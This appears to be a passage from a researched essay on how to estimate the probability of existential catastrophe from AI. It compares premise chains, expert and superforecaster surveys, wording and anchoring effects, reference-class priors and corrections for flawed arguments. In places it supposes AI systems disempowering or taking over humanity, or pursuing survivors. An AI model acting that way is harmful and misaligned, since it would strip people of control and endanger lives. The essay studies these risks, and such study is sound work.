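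The forecasters' low product also depends on a value judgment. They gave only 40% to premise 6, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product to 0.5%.

### Recent direct estimates

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers on this question. Katja Grace led all four, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The group published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so they don't reflect the events of 2026.

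According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

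The median estimate for extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline, was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median had doubled from 5% in 2023, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few respondents change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the pooled median would have been below 10% if slightly fewer had done so. The doubling is weak evidence that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

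The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow and AI becomes a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures were 5% and 10%.

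Each set of figures assumes one scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. Giving the rapid scenario a 30% probability and the slow one 70% would produce a combined estimate of 4.4% by 2100. These weights are invented and leave no room for anything in between.

The same institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%. For human extinction by 2100 from any cause, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the tournament's lead author, gives 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts.

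| Group | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 2.13% |
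| AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | All six of Carlsmith's premises | 2070 | 1% |

The rows differ in the event being estimated as well as in who answered. An event that kills a tenth of humanity need not be an existential catastrophe, and a permanent takeover by AI systems might be one even if it killed few people. So the experts' 10% for rapid progress is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the probability of existential catastrophe.

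Even people who know the subject well confuse extinction with existential catastrophe. In his Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander compared the tournament's extinction figures with a 16% chance of extinction by 2100 that he attributed to the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's figure was for existential catastrophe, so part of the sixteenfold difference Alexander found between Ord and the superforecasters comes from their estimating differently defined events.

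The threshold for harm matters even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if nothing changed. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median expert gave it a 62% chance.

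### How the wording changes the answer

Anyone who builds a premise chain at least has to write down which event the number refers to. A direct estimate relies heavily on one sentence in a questionnaire to define the event, and respondents may not read that sentence closely.

AI Impacts tested this in its 2023 survey by giving different respondents different versions of its question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances". Respondents asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems gave a median of 10%. The second question is narrower, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so its probability should not be higher. The more specific wording probably brought to mind a vivid scenario that the general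 wording did not.

The researchers' forecasts of AI progress also depend on the wording. In the December 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that all occupations would be automatable by 2098, Portfolio reports. The definitions differ somewhat, but a machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

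In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), audience members at Harvard answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before an event on AI risk. Their median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank space for a number. But people who come to such an event are likely to be worried already, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the wording contributed.

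The answer format can greatly change the estimates of people who have little practice with small probabilities. Karger described to 80,000 Hours an experiment in which members of the public estimated the risk of extinction. Those who answered with a percentage typically gave a few percent. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, and their median was below one in ten million. Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format because they are more used to such numbers, but anyone who treats 1% as the smallest sensible answer will overstate a risk much smaller than that. The same habit could have raised the superforecasters' 1% above their 0.2%.

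### What a direct estimate can contain that a chain leaves out

A direct estimate can cover routes to catastrophe that a premise chain doesn't list. If the question is about any existential catastrophe from AI, these routes can include carelessness, misuse and mechanisms that the forecaster could not describe in advance.

However, a direct estimate includes those routes only if the question is broad enough to cover them. Good Judgment's overall question was about all six premises being true, so unlisted routes should not have raised the answer. Some forecasters may have thought it was about power-seeking AI in general, in which case their 1% would include a little of the probability from unlisted routes. The AGI question was broad enough to include them. Checking a chain's arithmetic requires a direct estimate of the conjunction, while covering what the chain leaves out requires a separate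 estimate of the whole event.

A direct estimate may also draw on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot easily put into words. An engineer who has watched many software projects may feel that a safety plan will fail under deadline pressure without being able to say which premise this affects. Carlsmith did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, but he thinks that a lot depends on how much weight a person gives each consideration, and that successful forecasters may have their greatest advantage in this weighting. Such weights are hard to argue about, and they would show up more in a forecaster's numbers than in their stated reasons.

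How much we should trust this kind of judgment depends on how people acquired it. A chess master's feel for a position comes from thousands of finished games. Superforecasters have had similar practice with questions about elections and wars, which were settled within a year or two. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on the design of forecasting tournaments, predicts that the people who do best in them will be "short-range belief updaters" more often than long-range visionaries. Nobody has had feedback on a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2070. People may still have useful tacit knowledge about parts of the question, such as how companies respond to accidents, but less about whether a misaligned system could take over the world.

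Finally, a direct estimate can account for how premises depend on one another. Someone who imagines sudden AI progress may see at once that alignment would be harder and correction slower, without working out any conditional probabilities. This corrects for a mistake that makes premise-chain estimates too low, where people don't raise the probabilities of later premises enough when they assume the earlier ones are true. But they may also forget scenarios with slower progress, which makes their direct estimate too high.

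### What contaminates a direct estimate

People who have just seen a number tend to give answers close to it, even when the number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

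A forecaster may reasonably take published estimates of AI risk into account, but many people now start from the same one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The figure appeared in the headline of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). AI Impacts published its median of 10% in the same month. Anyone who answers a survey about AI risk after that has probably seen the figure, and if they repeat it, their answer adds little to those of Hubinger and the earlier respondents.

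People who repeat an estimate may also change the event it refers to. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from the public-affairs broadcaster TVW, quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describing the median view in the AI Impacts survey as about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". It does not mention that the survey question also covered disempowerment. A viewer who uses 10% as a starting point for the risk of extinction is using an estimate for a broader event.

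Language models are an extreme example of how repetition can shape estimates. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations models generated for their estimates of about 10% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and more of the models may have relied on such sources without mentioning them. People have sources of information that language models lack, so this is only an analogy, but a person who has read the same polls and cannot say where their own 10% came from is in a rather similar position.

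The effect of mood on an estimate is harder to detect. Carlsmith's central estimate changed with his mood even though he had written down a credence for every step. Someone who gives only one number has even less to keep it stable, and may not notice that it has changed since last month.

Social pressure could push direct estimates up or down. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post about a survey of people who work on long-term AI risk, suggested that people with lower estimates might be more willing to give them publicly under their own names, and that knowing who ran the survey might have influenced respondents. The commenter was guessing at why different surveys had disagreed and had no measurements. In an office where most people are alarmed, someone might be embarrassed to answer 0.1%. Anonymous answers reduce this pressure, and so does collecting everyone's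 first estimate before any discussion, as Good Judgment did.

Some of these problems affect premise chains too, because each credence in a chain is itself a direct estimate of one premise. A forecaster who has 10% in mind can adjust six credences until their product is roughly 10%. The chain makes this easier to catch, since a reader can ask for the reasons behind each credence.

### Averaging two answers from one person

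A person who has both a premise chain's product and a direct estimate might average them. Psychologists have studied whether one person's repeated guesses are worth averaging, but they used questions with known answers.

Averaging two guesses helps when one is too high and the other too low. Suppose the true value is 40. Guesses of 30 and 60 miss by 10 and 20, but their average is 45, which misses by only 5. Guesses of 50 and 60 also miss by 10 and 20, but their average misses by 15, the same as their average error. The error of the average never exceeds the average of the two errors, but it can exceed the error of the better guess. The benefit therefore depends on how often a person's second guess falls on the other side of the true value from the first.

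Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people eight questions about world facts, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked, without warning, for a second guess at each question, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of a second person's opinion, and waiting three weeks raised this to about a third, probably because people who answer again immediately still remember their first answer and the reasoning behind it.

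In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) tested whether people could benefit from averaging their own estimates without waiting between them. Participants estimated the dates of 40 historical events. One group then had to assume that their first answers were wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether each answer was too high or too low, and give a new one. The other group just answered again. Averaging each person's two answers reduced the error by about 4% in the first group and hardly at all in the second. Averaging a person's first answer with another participant's reduced it by about 7%. Arguing against their own answers therefore gave people more than half the benefit of asking someone else, but both benefits were small.

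A much larger study found the same pattern outside the laboratory. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*, analysed 1.2 million guesses from competitions with prizes. Averaging a person's own guesses improved accuracy, more so when time had passed between the guesses. But averaging many guesses from one person was barely more accurate than averaging two guesses from different people.

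Part of the reason is that averaging removes only the error that varies from one attempt to the next. Kauk asked each language model the question five times at each setting. Stable differences between models and settings accounted for about 54% of the variance in single answers and 85% of the variance in averages of five answers. The averages were much more repeatable, but if all five answers repeated the result of the same opinion poll, averaging them brought the estimate no closer to the truth.

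A forecaster reaches the product of a premise chain and a direct estimate by different methods, so the two differ more than two quick guesses about airports do and are more likely to err in opposite directions. But the same person supplies both, so a mistaken belief about how AI will develop can make both too low or both too high.

### When splitting a question up improves the answer

*Judgmental decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) compares estimating a quantity directly with estimating several parts and multiplying them. In two earlier studies, multiplying the parts was more accurate for nine problems in which the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. For six other problems, it was no better than a direct guess. In MacGregor and Armstrong's own experiments, with 280 people, ten problems and 1,078 estimates, multiplying the parts again helped with extreme and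 uncertain quantities, but it often made estimates worse for other quantities.

These results may not favour premise chains here, even though the probability of AI catastrophe is uncertain and, on many people's estimates, close to zero. The experiments used quantities that are exactly the product of their parts. A country's annual milk consumption, for example, is its population multiplied by the average amount each person drinks. Carlsmith's product, however, leaves out some routes to catastrophe. His later credences are also conditional on surprising events, so estimating them requires imagining a different world, which estimating a population does not.

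All these studies concern quantities that somebody could check, so applying them to AI catastrophe is an extrapolation. No experiment shows how much accuracy a forecaster gains there by averaging the product of the premise probabilities with a direct estimate. The most useful lesson is probably about the order and timing of the questions. Good Judgment asked forecasters to compare their product with a direct estimate after they had gone through all six premises, so the product could easily have served as an anchor. A future project could ask half the forecasters for a direct estimate first and for the premises several weeks later, and reverse the order for the other half. Comparing the first answers of the two halves would show how far the two methods differ before either has influenced the other.

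## What past cases can say: reference classes and priors

Premise chains and direct estimates both depend on how the forecaster expects AI to develop. Counting past cases gives a *prior*, a starting probability that other people can check. The forecaster sets it before considering what is special about this case.

No reference class contains a human extinction, so a forecaster needs a rule for turning zero events into a probability. The forecaster then has to convert that probability to the period of interest, because some classes give a risk per year and others a risk per invention.

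### A rule for zero events

Zero extinctions in three cases is a frequency of 0%, but three cases are far too few to show that something cannot happen. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule that avoids this problem. After s catastrophes in n trials, the probability of a catastrophe in the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The rule follows from treating every possible rate of catastrophe, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely before seeing any cases. This has the same effect as adding one imaginary catastrophe and one imaginary safe case to the record. After n trials without a catastrophe, the probability of one in the next trial is 1/(n + 2), and the probability of at least one in the next k trials is k/(n + k + 1).

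The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial. The table applies the rule to five choices of trial. The two counts of inventions are calculated backward from figures in Freitas-Groff (2023), *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which collects reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman AI. The other counts are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far without extinction | Forecast | Chance of human extinction |
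|---|---|---|---|
| A year of *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | Next 50 years | 0.025% |
| A year since AI research began | 70 | Next 50 years | 41% |
| A threatening invention (long list) | 81 | Next such invention | 1.2% |
| A threatening invention (short list) | 7 | Next such invention | 11% |
| The arrival of a species more capable than humans | 0 | Next such arrival | 50% |

The top two rows both count years without an extinction, but one answer is more than 1,600 times the other because the counts start from different dates. Counting months instead of years would hardly change either answer. Seventy safe years cannot support a low probability for the next fifty, whatever the danger is. The bottom row has no cases, so its 50% is just the assumption that went into the rule.

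Laplace's rule also treats the trials as alike. A safe year when AI programs played draughts is little evidence about the risk in a year when AI systems do scientific research, so even counting 70 safe years may be too generous.

Freitas-Groff uses a different rule for inventions, (s + 0.5)/(n + 1), which adds only half an imaginary catastrophe and half an imaginary safe case. It gives 0.6% for the long list and about 6% for the short one, roughly half of Laplace's answers, so the choice of rule matters much less here than the choice of list. He also calculates how high the true rate could be before a clean record became very surprising. The seven safe inventions on the short list rule out very little, because each could have had a 48.7% chance of causing extinction and there would still be a 1% chance of getting through all of them.

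The same difficulty affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews Tom Davidson's 2021 method, which uses base rates from technological development. The method's central estimates for AGI range from the 2030s to the middle of this century, depending mainly on what counts as a trial and how fast the inputs to AI research are growing. According to the paper, the method is more useful as a check on detailed models, which may share errors, than for its specific outputs. A forecaster could use it in the same way to check Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems become feasible by 2070, but it provides no evidence about his other five premises.

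### Background extinction rates

The longest record is our own species' survival. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to put an upper bound on the risk from all natural causes combined, including unidentified ones. If the extinction rate is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. The right-hand column converts their annual bounds to 50-year bounds.

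| Record of survival | Chance of surviving that long at the bound | Annual bound | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | About 1 in a million | 1 in 14,000 | 0.36% |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.057% |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0057% |

These are upper bounds, and a best guess would be lower. For the same 200,000 years, Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of about 1 in 200,000.

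These figures can't be used for AI because, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out, the bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Our ancestors did not face nuclear weapons or AI. The paper gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year would still have been more than four times the paper's most cautious bound.

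Someone might still use known threats to judge how hard it is to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* points out that extinction would require eliminating virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they live in, and leaving any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Freitas-Groff collects estimates for asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and similar threats, and none exceeds 0.06% over fifty years. He thinks these figures are probably too low for superhuman AI, because a system with goals, unlike an asteroid, might pursue survivors. The figures also leave out catastrophes short of extinction.

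### Only survivors can count

Our history cannot include a technology that killed everyone. Observers will always find that their species has survived so far, however dangerous its past was. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations each develop ten dangerous technologies. If each technology has a 20% chance of causing extinction, about 107 civilisations survive. If each has a 0.1% chance, about 990 survive. In both cases, every surviving historian counts ten technologies and no extinctions. Historians can read this record differently, depending on whether they take their own existence as given. A historian who thinks of her civilisation as one of the original 1,000 should take its survival as evidence for the 0.1% risk over the 20% risk, by about nine to one. A historian who takes her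 own existence as given would expect the same record at either risk, so she learns nothing from it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how far this effect could distort their bounds. They assume only that early humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own history. If reaching that stage was a matter of chance, the bias is small, because with a high extinction rate the few species that reached it would usually have done so early and would look back on a shorter past than ours. Even if the stage is extremely unlikely in any given year, their most cautious bound rises only by a factor of about 1.2.

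The bias becomes severe if observers need a fixed period, such as 195,000 years, to develop. Any species able to estimate its extinction rate would then have survived at least that long, whatever the rate. The three researchers find a fixed period implausible because biological and cultural change nearly always involves chance. They also cite evidence of artwork and advanced tools in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

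Their correction does not weaken the record since 1945, because people could already study their own history by then. Freitas-Groff likewise thinks that nuclear and biological risks are too recent to be much affected by this selection. But a historian who takes it as given that she is alive today would learn very little from the clean record of modern inventions. Data that do not depend on human survival are safer to use. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years, and our survival did not require most of that period to be free of them. Disasters that killed many people but left others to record them are another source.

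### Failed predictions of doom

People have often predicted the end of the world, and so far they have been wrong. *On AI Doom*, a blog post, grants that it would be rational to discount today's fears if every earlier generation had also had a well-reasoned argument for expecting the end, but asks whether they did. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a similar worry from an interview with an AI safety researcher. The best objection the researcher had heard was that anyone persuaded by this sort of argument would have to believe many other people with strange claims. The researcher agreed that such arguments are weaker evidence than policymakers normally use.

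The prior depends on which past predictions we include in the reference class. Suppose, for illustration, that we count a hundred failed prophecies of every kind. Laplace's rule would then give about 1%. If only five of them rested on arguments as careful as the current ones, and we counted only those, the rule would give 14%. A sceptic who includes religious prophecies needs to explain why their failure tells us anything about arguments from computer science. But if a defender of those arguments excludes everything except AI, there are no past cases left from which to estimate a prior.

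People can also easily mistake a warning for a failed prediction when the event doesn't happen. If Kennedy was right that the risk of nuclear war in 1962 was one in three, peace was still the most likely outcome. If someone warns of a 5% risk and nothing happens, that is only weak evidence against the warning. And if a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record that the prediction was correct.

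Carlsmith reports two doubts of this kind about his own argument. One is that his picture of the future feels like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspects that such visions are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He still thinks people can make some specific claims about the future, such as whether the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter.

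His other doubt is that the friends and colleagues he talks to most about these issues are heavily selected for being concerned. He is selected in the same way, since he chose to write the report and to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. If a hundred people hear an argument and the five who find it convincing go on to work on it, their agreement is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

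Neither doubt is based on a count of past cases, so neither gives a probability. Both are good reasons to lower an estimate that ignores them, but Carlsmith says he tried to "hazily incorporate" them into his credences. A reader who lowers his 5% for the same two reasons may be counting them twice. The doubt about detailed visions is also partly a doubt that several conditions will all hold, and Carlsmith already allows for that by multiplying the probabilities of six things that must all go wrong.

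### Earlier inventions

Superhuman AI would be an invention, so earlier inventions seem the most natural reference class. For inventions that looked threatening in advance, Freitas-Groff estimates a chance of extinction between about 0.6% and 6%, with a weighted average of 3.9%. His estimates of how often a major invention transforms society range from 1.25% to 17.8%.

Both ranges depend on subjective lists. He had to decide which inventions would have seemed threatening at the time, and whether to group related ones. Someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a reason to lengthen or shorten the list.

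A deeper problem is that the class may mix very different technologies. A new explosive can make a war worse, but it does not make plans or resist control. If danger comes mainly from technologies that can act for themselves, a hundred safe inventions of other kinds are weak evidence about AI. But restricting the class to such technologies leaves only AI systems, and those built so far are less capable than the ones people worry about.

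### Displaced species and societies

People worried about AI often compare it with the arrival of humans. Bostrom observes that gorillas now depend on what people do because people have cleverer brains. The record here does contain extinctions, so a forecaster can calculate frequencies. But these depend on which species count as newly intelligent and which as potential victims.

About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) disappeared shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the estimate is 50%. Freitas-Groff also considers including other intelligent species in the reference class. To his knowledge, only humans among the eight great ape species have caused extinctions, so he divides the 50% by eight to get about 6%. Dividing by 450 primate species instead gives 0.1%.

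The prior also depends on which species humanity is compared with. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* puts the number of vertebrate species lost since 1900 at about 543. Among the 29,400 species it evaluates, the normal background rate would produce nine extinctions between 1900 and 2050. The 543 losses are far more than the background rate would produce, but they are less than 2% of 29,400. A forecaster who compares humanity with mammoths therefore gets a prior more than 25 times as high as one who compares it with a typical vertebrate over the past century. Other human species might be a closer match than either, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that our own lineage probably drove some of them to extinction.

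The converted figure also depends on how fast AI would act. The megafauna disappeared over tens of thousands of years. If superhuman AI changed the world at the same pace, it would cause practically no extinctions in its first fifty years. If the pace depended instead on the amount of computation, those fifty years could contain as much thinking as all of human history up to that point. Freitas-Groff gives the two assumptions equal weight.

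The best objection to this class is that people decide how to build AI systems and can test them before release, whereas no other species designed humans. This should make the species figures too high. Humans also live nearly everywhere and can recognise and respond to threats. Others object that disease, predation and over-harvesting killed the animals, and that AI would not harm people in those ways. Freitas-Groff replies that all of these are cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem without regard for its neighbours, which AI could also do. He has no strong view but leans slightly towards thinking the figures are too low, because superhuman AI might be far more intelligent in absolute terms and able to improve itself.

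Another reference class is human societies that met more powerful ones. Spain conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, and disease and violence killed a large part of their populations, but their descendants are still alive. Such cases suggest that losing control is more common than extinction. But the conquerors were human and wanted labour and taxes from the people they ruled, whereas advanced AI might not need anything from us.

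Freitas-Groff finds the same pattern in his wider collection, which also covers governments and corporations. His priors for the share of current human resources that AGI would control run from 5% to 60%, far above his priors for extinction. He expects the right prior for existential catastrophe to fall between the two.

### Whether any class is suitable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject all these classes. They accept that no event has a single correct reference class and that suitability is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might change by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for insurance. The choice is much less clear for a country leaving the eurozone, since the class could be failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions.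 They think a suitable class is harder to find for extinction from AI than for any event forecasters have dealt with successfully. In their view, we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or accidents with mass deaths about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Asteroids are their example of an extinction risk that people can estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate how big an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which nobody has a comparable physical model.

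They also argue that a good record on other questions cannot make up for the missing reference class. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent record.

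This is a strong argument against presenting any one of these priors as a measurement, but a weaker one against using priors at all. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy, where a government has to justify costly restrictions to people who disagree. They don't object to forecasting the risk as an academic activity or to companies using the forecasts.

A related complaint is that opponents just counter each other's reference classes with their own, which critics call "reference-class tennis". Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the spread of their frequencies shows what range is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows what a person has to believe to reach an extreme answer. Someone with a very high prior is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, and someone with a tiny one is probably relying on asteroids.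 They can then argue about which comparison is better.

Several poor reference classes can bound the probability in this way, but only loosely. If AI differs from every past case in the same respect, for instance by being able to plan against us, the estimates from all the classes could be too low, and adding more natural disasters to the list would not correct them.

The other reply is that nobody can avoid having a prior. A government that ignores AI risk until it sees a proper reference class is acting as if the risk were low. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is sensible only if an invasion is very unlikely, a judgment nobody can base on a count of past invasions. They also say that 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist, which puts their threshold near 0.015%. Setting that threshold requires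 some view of what a low risk would be, though it is not their own estimate of the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice raises the same difficulty. They recommend policies that are helpful even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter under the essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for a government, but it gives someone who only wants the most accurate estimate no reason to choose a low one.

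### A range for use with other estimates

Freitas-Groff's summary for fifty years shows how wide a range of probabilities the reference classes allow. The figures are for human extinction, except those for products, which are for a serious defect.

| Class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted arithmetic average | Weighted geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
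| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Defects in consumer products | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known extinction threats | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

His prior for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. On the log-odds scale, that range runs from −9.2 to −1.6, which is wider than the distance from 50% to 0.1%. Averaging everything doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic average is about 4%, while the geometric average is about 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower, because it gives much more weight to the tiny probabilities.

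Most of the fifty-year figures are conditional on superhuman AI and cover the first fifty years after it exists, although he presents the result as a prior for 2070. Someone who sees only a 40% chance of superhuman AI by then would have to multiply a conditional prior of 4% by 0.4, giving 1.6%. If they expect it to arrive late, they would also need to use a period shorter than fifty years.

In ordinary project forecasting, as Flyvbjerg describes it, the forecaster uses a reference class to move a best guess towards the class average and to widen the range of uncertainty towards the spread of outcomes in the class. For AI catastrophe there is no agreed average, so most of the benefit comes from the widening. A forecaster who confidently estimates 0.001% is below nearly every frequency in the collection except those for natural disasters and other cases at or near zero, and should be able to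 name the evidence that justifies the estimate. So should one who estimates 90%, which is higher than any frequency in the table. An estimate of 1% or 5% is compatible with the range, but so are many others, and the range gives little reason to prefer one of them.

Freitas-Groff also updated his priors on arguments specific to AI, which made all his final probabilities higher than the priors. In a discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that the exercise had still lowered his probability of extinction and made him think AI was more important.

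## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

The probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 5.1%, but the argument behind that figure could be flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to include this possibility in an estimate. The paper considers disasters that scientists had judged extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Its correction has a rather different effect when the estimate is already a few percent.

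### The formula

Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues think it would be naive to adopt that figure, because the report may contain an unnoticed mistake. The figure is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Either A is true when the catastrophe happens or it is false, so

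P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not-A).

Applying the multiplication rule to each part gives

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A).

The report supplies only P(X | A). The reader has to supply the failure chance, P(not-A), and the fallback probability, P(X | not-A).

In the example, the argument looks very solid, so Ord and colleagues set the chance that it is flawed at one in a thousand. They think the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, so they set the fallback probability at one in a thousand too. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was wrong than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

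The correction applies even to a report that concludes the catastrophe is impossible. P(X | A) is then zero, but the second term stays the same.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an estimate could, in general, just as easily mean the true risk is lower. But practically any fallback estimate is higher than one in a billion. They also consider the possibility that their own paper is wrong. Even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take such reports at face value, the probability would be 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million. This is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

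### How often arguments fail

To estimate the failure chance, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theories (T), the model built from them (M) and the calculations (C). The theories and the model only have to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian mechanics, for example, is adequate for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons. If slips in calculation are independent of the rest, then

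P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

With invented values of 95%, 80% and 99%, the argument has a 75% chance of being sound.

All three kinds of failure have happened. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because physicists in his day did not know about radioactive decay, which heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

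Small slips are common even when lives are at stake. Studies suggest that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubt that the analysts' error rate is many orders of magnitude lower, and suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

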